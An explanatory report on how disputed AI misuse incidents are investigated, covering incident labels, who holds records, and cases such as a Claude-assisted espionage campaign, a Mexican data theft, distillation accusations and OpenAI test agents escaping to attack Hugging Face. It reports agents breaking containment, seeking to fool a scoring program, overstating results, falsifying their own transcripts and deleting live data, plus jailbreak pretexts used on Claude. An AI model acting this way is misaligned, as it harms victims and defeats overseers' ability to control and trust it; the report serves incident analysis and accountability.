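# Establishing the facts of disputed AI misuse incidents

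## What is disputed when an AI incident is contested

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. There are competing definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that policy bodies mostly count harm that has occurred, while some public databases also count near misses.

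An incident is contested when the parties give contradictory accounts or classify the same facts differently. The parties are usually the developer that trained the model, the provider that hosts it or builds a product on it, the user, and the victim. Often a security firm and a government are also involved.

### Four kinds of incident, and how they overlap

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or a classifier that blocks requests. A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets past a model's safeguards. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, treats jailbreaking as an attack by the system's main user, who might present a forbidden request as role-play or write it in an encoding that the safety training did not cover. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates jailbreaks from ordinary unsafe behaviour by testing a plainly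 harmful request first, then the same request disguised. A harmful answer to the plain request shows weak safety, and the jailbreak result measures how much worse the system does on the disguised one.

Misuse is a person's harmful use of a system, with or without a jailbreak. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, codes an event as misuse whenever someone used the system contrary to its intended purpose, even if the system worked as designed.

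In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page, and those instructions turn the model against its user. The attack works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. (NIST calls this the indirect form, since the attacker never talks to the model.)

A system failure is harm caused when the model, its safeguards or its deployment did not work as intended, without anyone seeking that harm. In the standard example, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. Such cases seem to be common among agents, which are AI systems that act through tools instead of only producing text. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, examined 72 agent incidents with real-world harm and found no attacker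 in 62. Their catalogue draws on public reports, and a successful covert misuse is less likely to become public than a deleted database, so the true share of incidents without an attacker is probably lower.

One event can fit several of these descriptions. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. This was a prompt injection, but it was also a system failure because, as Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the software around the model filtered neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) lists it as a demonstrated exploit rather than realised harm, since nobody documented a harmed customer.

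Classification schemes differ even on the broad question of whether prompt injection is intended or unintended harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, classifies attacks on AI systems as intentional harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompt injection as unintentional harm, because the person who deployed the agent did not want the result. Neither is mistaken, because the two schemes are based on different people's intentions. The OECD's automated incident monitor leaves the choice open in one entry, *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), which attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction or misuse".

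AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a practitioners' site, sensibly concludes that investigators should categorize an incident at the end of an investigation. At the start, nobody usually knows whether the agent acted, was a tool or was a target.

### Five questions that the parties run together

What happened is a question of fact, and first reports often get it wrong. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware ran the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the loss to human error, according to Wang and colleagues. This was one of only two records out of 253 that a primary source contradicted outright. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model.

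Who did it is also a question of fact, but it can be answered at several levels. Investigators may trace an incident only to a machine or an account, or further to the person behind it or the state that person works for, and evidence for one level may do little to establish the next.

How the harm came about is mostly a factual question, but the answer can depend on a definition. To find that a user "bypassed" a safeguard, an investigator has to know what the safeguard was supposed to stop. Two parties can also largely agree on events and still disagree about how the harm came about, as happened after an outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes on its own, with an operator's permissions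 and no mandatory second review. Amazon called the cause "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and added that it had since made peer review mandatory for production access. Both accounts can be true, because the agent took the destructive step and people had given it the power to do so. The dispute is largely over which of the two to call the cause.

Disputes over how serious an incident was involve both measurement and definition. Investigators can count lost records, hours offline or people hurt, but whether the total amounts to a "serious incident" depends on whose threshold applies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The OECD monitor's first entry on the break-in, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), listed it as disruption of critical infrastructure, while a later entry, *Autonomous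 AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), listed it as harm to property.

Who is answerable is a legal and moral question. It depends on the answers to the other questions, but logs do not record the answer. *Whose Risks Count?* tells its coders not to judge whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, on the ground that this is a legal question. Chocron and colleagues similarly define unintentional harm by the operator's aim alone, which leaves open how bad the harm was and whether the operator is liable for it.

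### Who holds the records

The factual questions are harder to settle because no one party can see everything. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical investment firm whose AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has its logs, prompts and records of the assistant's tool calls, but not the model. The developer has the model and its training data, and can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples. The regulator starts with the harmful outputs and whatever the firm hands over, then learns that the developer has already updated the model. All three study the same event, but they can defend conclusions of high, medium and low confidence, depending on the evidence each could access.

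The table shows the usual distribution, but one company may fill two of these roles, and any of the records may be missing because nobody stored them.

| Party | Records it usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Prompts and outputs, account data, safeguard decisions (refusals, blocked requests), model versions, training data | The agent's actions outside the model's interface; the damage at the victim's end |
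| Provider | Application logs, system instructions, tool calls, permission settings, documents the agent retrieved | The model's internals and training data |
| Victim | Network and server traces, backups, messages received | The model, session and account behind the traffic |
| Security firm | Copies of the victim's traces, patterns from earlier cases | The developer's and provider's logs, unless they share them |
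| Government | Intelligence, incident reports that companies file, material it obtains by legal order | Most company logs at the outset |

The gap between what the victim and the developer can each see matters most for attribution. Chocron and colleagues describe an affected service that sees hostile traffic with no sign of which account produced it, while the company serving the model keeps logs tied to accounts but has no efficient way to find the right session. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what agents from several organisations do when they work together, assumes that no party holds the whole record.

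### What each label is worth

Liability is the most obvious reason for the parties to an AI incident to prefer one description of it over another. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026) summarises a suit by families of people shot at Florida State University. The families allege that ChatGPT gave the attacker detailed planning advice and that OpenAI failed to put adequate safety measures in place. The same issue arose when police said that a man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to research explosives. Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, asked at what point the tool is to blame.

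Every label for an incident has drawbacks for the developer. Calling it a "jailbreak" lets the developer blame the user, but admits that the safeguards failed. Calling it "misuse without a jailbreak" avoids admitting a breach, but raises the question of why no safeguard prevented the misuse. "Prompt injection" implicates both an outside attacker and whoever let the agent read untrusted material, which is often the provider. "System failure" leaves nobody outside the companies to blame, so it is usually the label that helps a victim seeking compensation.

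How an incident is labelled also affects whether and how quickly it must be reported, as Sidhu and colleagues explain. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk AI system (the "provider" in EU law) has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. Classifying damage as harm to "property" rather than "infrastructure" can therefore extend the deadline by almost two weeks. Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, an incident in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring may have to be reported even if no one has been hurt, provided it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and did not come from a test designed to provoke it. The definition does not cover a person who jailbreaks the same model and does modest damage.

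Access to the market can also depend on the label. In June 2026 the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over a technique whose danger Anthropic disputed. The governance scholar Gillian Hadfield wrote in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that there was no neutral way to settle the dispute.

Damage to reputation is harder to put a price on, but companies clearly care about it. After reports in March 2026 that AI-written code had caused outages in Amazon's online shop, the company replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the documents were prepared. Outsiders cannot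 tell whether the deletion was an honest correction or an attempt to make the company look better. A security firm has the opposite incentive, since a novel attack brings it more attention than a wrong setting. A government has reason to be careful about blaming another state, because the accusation strains relations and may require it to reveal how it knows.

### One deletion, told three ways

Suppose that a furniture wholesaler rents an ordering assistant from a software company, and that the assistant is an agent running on another company's model. One evening, after a clerk has typed some instructions, the agent deletes three years of live order history. (The case is invented, though the third version borrows from Replit.)

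The developer believes that the clerk had a grudge and jailbroke the model. In the developer's account, he first asked the agent to erase the orders. When it refused, he told it that this was a recovery drill and that the live table was a dummy copy, and the agent went ahead.

According to the provider, the incident was misuse without a jailbreak. It says the clerk asked for the deletion in plain words, the wholesaler's administrator had given clerks the right to delete orders, and the agent carried out an authorised request.

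The wholesaler says the clerk only wanted to clear out some test orders. This is a system failure, because the provider had left the test setup connected to the live database and the agent ran its command without checking.

The developer and the provider agree that a clerk wanted to get rid of the orders, but they disagree about how the AI responded. To decide between their accounts, an investigator needs the developer's log of prompts and safeguard decisions. The log would show whether the AI refused and was then told the story about a drill, or whether it accepted a plain request without refusing.

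To settle the dispute between the provider and the wholesaler, an investigator needs the provider's application log, which allows the clerk's message to be compared with the agent's tool call. The provider is right if the clerk named the live orders, and the wholesaler is right if he named the test orders but the command hit the live table.

The developer's and the wholesaler's versions are harder to tell apart by the damage alone, because in both the agent treats a live table as disposable and the final command could be identical. They differ in where the false information came from. To find its source, investigators can check the assembled context, meaning the full text that the model received before it acted, against the history of the provider's configuration files. The error could be in the clerk's message, the provider's setup, or a supplier's invoice that the agent had read that afternoon.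 An error in the invoice would make the case a prompt injection, which none of the three had suspected. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the assembled context among the evidence that disappears fastest, because it is usually lost when the request ends unless someone logged it.

An AI agent's own account of what it did is weak evidence. Replit's agent misreported its actions, and Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its behaviour.

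Even if all these records survived and agreed with each other, people would still argue about who should pay, because in all three versions the agent could destroy three years of data without a second person's approval.

### Who should establish the facts

There are five main views on who should establish the facts. Some would rely on the developer, which has the fullest logs and can start investigating within hours. Others want the developer to invite outside reviewers, who would see much of the same material but did not build the system. A third group looks to governments, which already attribute cyberattacks by combining technical evidence with intelligence. A fourth favors the courts, because a judge can order unwilling parties to produce documents and answer questions under oath. A fifth proposes a permanent body, independent of all the parties, to investigate why incidents happen.

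## The case for relying on the developer's own investigation

The main argument for letting developers investigate is that only they can see some of the evidence. In the wholesaler's case, the log that would show whether the agent refused before it complied is on the developer's servers.

The developer's advantage is largest when no single request looks bad. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for careful data analysis. One such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is harvesting answers to train a rival model. An investigator with one victim's server logs, or even one account's full transcript, would miss this pattern.

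The developer can also act quickly, since it needs no court order or invitation to read its own logs and can close a misused account as soon as it finds one. Its staff already know which model version was in use and what each safeguard was supposed to stop, which an outsider would have to learn from them.

Confidentiality is another reason to rely on the developer's investigation, because activity logs are full of other people's work. Anthropic reported that one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the suspicious traffic with requests from unrelated customers, so anyone who received those logs would also see those customers' prompts. Publishing exactly how the developer caught an attacker would also help others avoid detection. On this view, the developer should investigate, tell victims and authorities what they need to know, and give everyone else a summary.

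### How a developer's inquiry runs

An inquiry starts when Anthropic's monitoring flags suspicious activity, or when an outsider notices it first and contacts the company. The monitoring includes classifiers (programs that sort traffic into suspicious and ordinary) and tools that look for coordinated behaviour across many accounts.

Investigators next look for other accounts that the same people control, using signs such as shared payment methods, related IP addresses, identical patterns of requests and synchronised timing. These signs can link accounts to each other without identifying who controls them. To name an organisation, the developer needs evidence that connects the accounts to information outside its own systems. Anthropic says, for example, that metadata attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior staff at the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

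Staff then read the transcripts to reconstruct what the users were trying to do and how far they got. A large campaign produces more text than people can read, so Anthropic's investigators made extensive use of the company's own model, Claude, to analyse the data from the 2025 espionage case. The company did not describe how the investigators checked that analysis.

Developers usually start banning accounts before they finish reviewing the evidence. An early ban limits the damage, but it also warns the attacker and cuts off new evidence. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the Chinese lab MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic could see this only because the campaign was still running.

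The developer also notifies victims and authorities. It has to identify the victims largely from the transcripts, so an organisation it overlooks may not be told.

Developers publish their findings last, if at all. A published threat report usually gives the attackers a code name and describes their targets by sector, their methods stage by stage, the model's role and the developer's response. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), for instance, describes a Russian espionage actor, GTG-20006, whose AI-assisted workflow rebuilt and redeployed its hacking tools whenever security products detected them. Developers tend to leave out the material that would let a reader check the story: victims' names, full transcripts, account records and often the technical traces of the attack.

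### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known inquiry of this kind began in mid-September 2025, when Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Over the next ten days its staff mapped the operation and banned accounts as they found them. Two months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an attack on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company said it had validated "a handful" of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002.

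According to Anthropic, the operators built a framework around Claude Code that broke an attack into small technical tasks and handed them to multiple instances of Claude. After a person entered a target, Claude scanned its network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People approved the move from scanning to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

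Anthropic's most quoted number is that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic inferred this from the pace and volume of requests and never said what it counted as a unit of work. The number also seems to exclude a lot of human effort. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that building the framework was the hardest part and that people did it. He added that Claude handed its scanning results to a person before continuing. Klein still thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten without the AI. The campaign could therefore be described as mostly automated or as heavily dependent on skilled people, depending on whether one counts the preparation.

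The account also has smaller problems. Anthropic's web summary, published under the same title, at first claimed thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. According to the full report, the operators posed as employees of security firms, but according to the summary, they told Claude that it was an employee of one. Both may have happened, but only the transcripts would show it, and Anthropic did not publish them. Anthropic also gave the date it detected the campaign but not the date the campaign began, so readers cannot tell how long the safeguards failed.

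Security researchers mostly complained about the report's lack of indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as server addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can search for in their own networks. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, said that this left defenders with nothing to act on, and that existing tools could already detect the techniques described. One consultant, quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted prompts, code samples and details of where the model had failed.

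Indicators matter for verification as well as defence, because a company that finds one in its own logs has independent evidence that the attack happened. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. If so, some outsiders can check parts of the story. But Klein did not name them, so the public cannot ask them what they found.

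BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that some researchers and AI practitioners went further, calling the report "made up" or overstated. It is much easier to support the claim that the report was overstated than the claim that it was made up. Missing indicators are a good reason to doubt the details, but they are not evidence that Anthropic invented a campaign it says it disclosed to victims and authorities.

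The attribution to China is harder to assess. The report gives no grounds for it. Klein later cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese state groups, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. He also said that the operators kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was further evidence he could not disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would pick a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one. She suggested they might have wanted to be noticed. That is possible, but it is a guess about motive, and convenience would explain the choice just as well.

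Later events made the method more credible but did not confirm this use of it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) noted that the 2025 activity had come to light only through Anthropic's monitoring. It contrasted this with a later breach in Mexico, where a criminal used a similar setup and researchers recovered the forensic record. The public therefore still has only Anthropic's word for the number of targets, the number of successful intrusions, the 80 to 90% figure and the link to the Chinese state.

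A transcript in which Claude reports a successful break-in is poor evidence of one, even for Anthropic, because Claude often overstated its findings during the operation and sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. The developer therefore has to ask the victim whether the break-in succeeded. Anthropic says that it "validated" the intrusions but does not explain how.

### The theft of Mexican government data

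In the Mexican case, the evidence came from an outside firm, Israel's Gambit Security. It was looking online for traces of active hackers when it found publicly accessible material from an attack, including long conversations with Claude. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's reporting, Gambit concluded that an unknown hacker had stolen 150 gigabytes of data from federal and local bodies, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

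The conversations show in some detail how the safeguards failed. The hacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme in which organisations pay people to find flaws in their systems. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, and pointed out that legitimate testers document their work. The hacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook, and Claude complied.

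Anthropic confirmed much of this. It said it had investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. It agreed that the hacker had jailbroken Claude after repeated probing, but added that Claude had still refused some requests during the campaign. Gambit's transcripts provide separate evidence of the jailbreak and the refusals, but the bans and any claim about when Anthropic first noticed the activity rest on Anthropic's word alone. It is unclear from Anthropic's reported statement whether its own monitoring had caught the hacker before Gambit got in touch, which is awkward for anyone who argues that developers are the best placed to detect misuse.

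OpenAI's statement fits the recovered material less well. The company said that it had identified attempts to use its models in breach of its policies, that its tools had refused, and that it had banned the accounts. But Gambit found that the hacker had turned to ChatGPT for advice on moving through the networks and on the chance of being detected. A second security firm, Dragos, analyzed more than 350 files from the attack on the Monterrey area's water utility and reported in *AI in the Breach* that GPT models had processed the collected data and written it up in structured Spanish. OpenAI may have been describing only the requests it had caught, but even then its statement was incomplete.

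Dragos also agrees with Gambit about Claude's role, calling Claude the primary technical executor. The files included a 17,000-line attack program that Claude had written. Claude had also identified a server that might lead to the utility's industrial controls and tried a long list of passwords on it, without success. Dragos found no evidence that the hacker had reached the controls. Its analysis is a useful second reading, but Gambit had asked Dragos to help with its investigation, so the two firms' findings are not fully independent.

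Two of the alleged victims disagreed. The national electoral institute said it had identified no breach or unauthorised access in recent months. The state government of Jalisco denied that anyone had breached its systems and said only federal networks were affected. The federal tax authority did not immediately comment, Claims Journal reported. Valverde (2026) reported in *Hackers Allegedly Used AI Platforms to Breach Mexican Government* that Mexico's anti-corruption ministry had opened inquiries into whether outside intruders or insiders misusing their credentials had taken the data.

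Anthropic's logs can show which commands Claude issued and what they returned, but tracing the data to a particular agency's servers requires that agency's records. None of the parties is disinterested, either. An agency has reason to deny a breach, and Gambit published its findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

### The accusations of model copying

The developers themselves were the alleged victims in the third case. In February 2026 two US labs accused Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, is a common and legitimate technique that developers use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

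OpenAI went first, with a memo to a US House committee. It accused the Chinese lab DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work and said it had detected new ways of evading its defences (Taipei Times, 2026). The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* quoted the memo's more specific claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

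Anthropic made its accusation less than two weeks later. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed each campaign to a particular lab with high confidence.

| Accused lab | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count | Main grounds Anthropic gave for the link |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, metadata traced to specific researchers |
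| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Metadata matching the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. It published a description of the evidence and an approximation of one prompt, but no account records, addresses or transcripts. Readers must take Anthropic's word for the counts and the links to named labs. The only other support is that OpenAI had separately accused DeepSeek and that, according to Anthropic, unnamed industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

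The link to a named lab most needs outside checking. Anthropic says the labs bought access through resellers. A reseller's address identifies the reseller rather than its customer, so the case against the lab depends heavily on the metadata. Anthropic did not say what the metadata contained.

The developer can count the exchanges in its logs, but the logs cannot show how much the copying mattered. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, considered some of the sample counts very small, perhaps enough for a minor training experiment. Establishing what the accused lab did with the exchanges would require that lab's training records.

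Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reported that none of the three labs had immediately responded to requests for comment. The Chinese government replied more fully, after US officials had taken up the accusations. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered the White House's version of them in April. In July, the White House's science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its new K3 model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier* (2026).

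The Chinese Ministry of Commerce replied five days later in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). It said that the accusations lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many US companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short time between American releases and Chinese ones, presumably to suggest that this left too little time to copy. This argument has some force against a claim about one new model, but less against a claim of continuous querying over many months.

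In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on the distillation of US AI models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported the agencies' claim that the querying dated back to at least late 2024. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* noted that the ministry had not rebutted the allegations one by one, and that the companies were not publicly known to have done so either.

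The advisory is a second source only if the agencies had intelligence of their own. Anthropic had said in February that it was passing technical indicators to the authorities, and if the agencies relied mainly on such material, they were repeating the labs' evidence.

### Can an interested party be believed?

A developer that investigates the misuse of its own model has a stake in the findings. Blaming a sophisticated foreign state makes a failure of the safeguards easier to forgive. Reporting that a model did most of the work of a hacking team is also a kind of advertisement for the model. Anthropic used its post on distillation to argue for chip export restrictions it already supported. The conflict of interest is greater when the developer's own agents did the damage, as in OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion.

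Defenders of developer-led inquiries can reply that a company which regularly publishes threat reports needs other security teams to believe its future ones. There is some sign of this pressure in Anthropic's conduct. Within a day, it corrected the request rate it had reported, and it volunteered that Claude had fabricated results, which made the report less effective as advertising.

Supporters of relying on the developer's investigation can also point to legal exposure. The company keeps the logs, and a plaintiff or regulator may later obtain them and compare them with what it published. If the report was false, the company could then face a deception case on top of an embarrassing incident. But this risk deters a company only if it expects someone to check the logs and the logs still exist.

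The last part of the reply is that victims have their own records and can contradict the developer. In Mexico, alleged victims did publicly dispute an account of a breach, though it came from a security firm rather than the developer. In the espionage case, Anthropic named no victims, and a company that has lost data to spies has little reason to come forward. Such a company's silence is therefore consistent with both Anthropic's account and a much less dramatic one.

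These checks seem to prevent fabrication better than selective reporting. Making up a campaign would be reckless because too many people could expose it. It is much less risky to choose a flattering percentage, or to mention the requests a model refused but not the ones it answered, when nobody else can read the logs. OpenAI's statement on Mexico looked complete until one compared it with the files the hacker had left publicly accessible.

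## The case for outside reviewers invited by the developer

A developer that wants people to believe its account can let outside reviewers read the logs. Because the developer has agreed to the review, they need no subpoena or new law and can start within days. They can read material that a developer would never publish, such as full transcripts of a model's reasoning, and then write their own account under their own names. In return, the developer sets the terms, and most of the disagreement about this kind of inquiry is over how much those terms matter.

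The best test of this approach so far is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. This was a system failure rather than misuse, and OpenAI held most of the evidence about its own mistake.

### How the two companies found they had the same incident

Hugging Face disclosed the breach first, on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company then discovered its own part in the attack. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. A day later, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside platform. Hugging Face replied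 that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found an OpenAI server name and the same outside account.

The two companies' separate records therefore supported each other, and OpenAI acknowledged its role in public on 21 July.

OpenAI's (2026) first statement was short and preliminary. Other industry executives demanded more, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face released a 23-page report at the end of July, to which OpenAI contributed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

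OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August. The same day, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) gave the outsiders' account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They wrote it for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

### What changed between July and August

| Question | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | Later accounts |
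|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model | OpenAI said on 28 July that the second model was an internal prototype never meant for release. Wijk and colleagues estimated that it powered about 95% of the agents involved |
| How many agents? | No number | About 1,200 exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack |
| Why Hugging Face? | To obtain test solutions | Mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked |
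| Who else was affected? | No other victim mentioned | Agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
| How did OpenAI notice? | Its security team discovered the activity internally | An alert about other activity came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and staff had seen earlier warning signs |

The correction about motive came mostly from the outside reviewers. OpenAI had first said that the models were so fixed on solving the test that they set out to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. The agents' written reasoning showed that they expected a scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about how to fool that program.

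They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't run the check they expected, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed. OpenAI confirmed this in its summary of the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but still called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. The motive matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would help against an agent that wants to copy them, but not against one that already has them and wants to deceive its examiner.

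The most damaging corrections came from OpenAI itself. In late May, an internal team saw agents passing messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the same kind of hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. It made some repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days. The company conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

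OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its understanding of what the models had done in its own network, at Hugging Face and to other third parties. OpenAI's technical report lists CrowdStrike among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers, and OpenAI itself told the public about the validation. This gives readers some reassurance, but they cannot weigh CrowdStrike's reasoning as they can with a report that has named authors and a section on its own limitations.

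The two August reports differ on at least one detail. OpenAI counted 14 Hugging Face credentials that one agent found and shared on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues, quoting the same outburst from that agent's reasoning, counted two working ones. The discrepancy is small and may have an innocent explanation, such as a different definition of "working". But the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement did not cover checking it, so nobody was responsible for reconciling the two reports.

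Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents, and that its report was less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from the affected systems. The reviewers partly filled this gap by describing instructions for each agent to use one specified weakness, with a warning that any other approach would fail.

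### The terms of the outside review

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the review with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after its first statement, and started that evening. OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises but invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, though almost everything the reviewers read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation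 and planned fixes. It also excluded the agents' message boards in May and their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

METR took no payment. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which the authors valued at roughly $400,000.

The reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work even if OpenAI objected. Beyond that, OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The reviewers' private report contained more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish only thirty, so they paraphrased others. It also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The reviewers stated at the top of the published report that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

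OpenAI gave the reviewers the data in stages. On the first visit they began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full store of agents' messages late on the last day. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set, but offered to proceed without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to proceed without it. In their next draft, the reviewers warned that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the calculation, got about 30%, and invited them back to see a more complete set on 15 August, eleven days before publication.

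OpenAI may have had several reasons for changing its mind, but the order of events suggests that the right to publish a limitation gives invited reviewers some bargaining power, even when they have no right to the data.

The final set held about 1,300 transcripts. To estimate how complete it was, the reviewers drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and had AI tools search for the moment when an agent wrote each one. The tools found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the message activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they put their coverage of the activity itself at a bit over 90%. These figures apply to one main message board during one week, so they don't measure how much the reviewers saw of everything the agents did from May to July.

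The extra data changed the findings. The reviewers learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified entries in their own transcripts.

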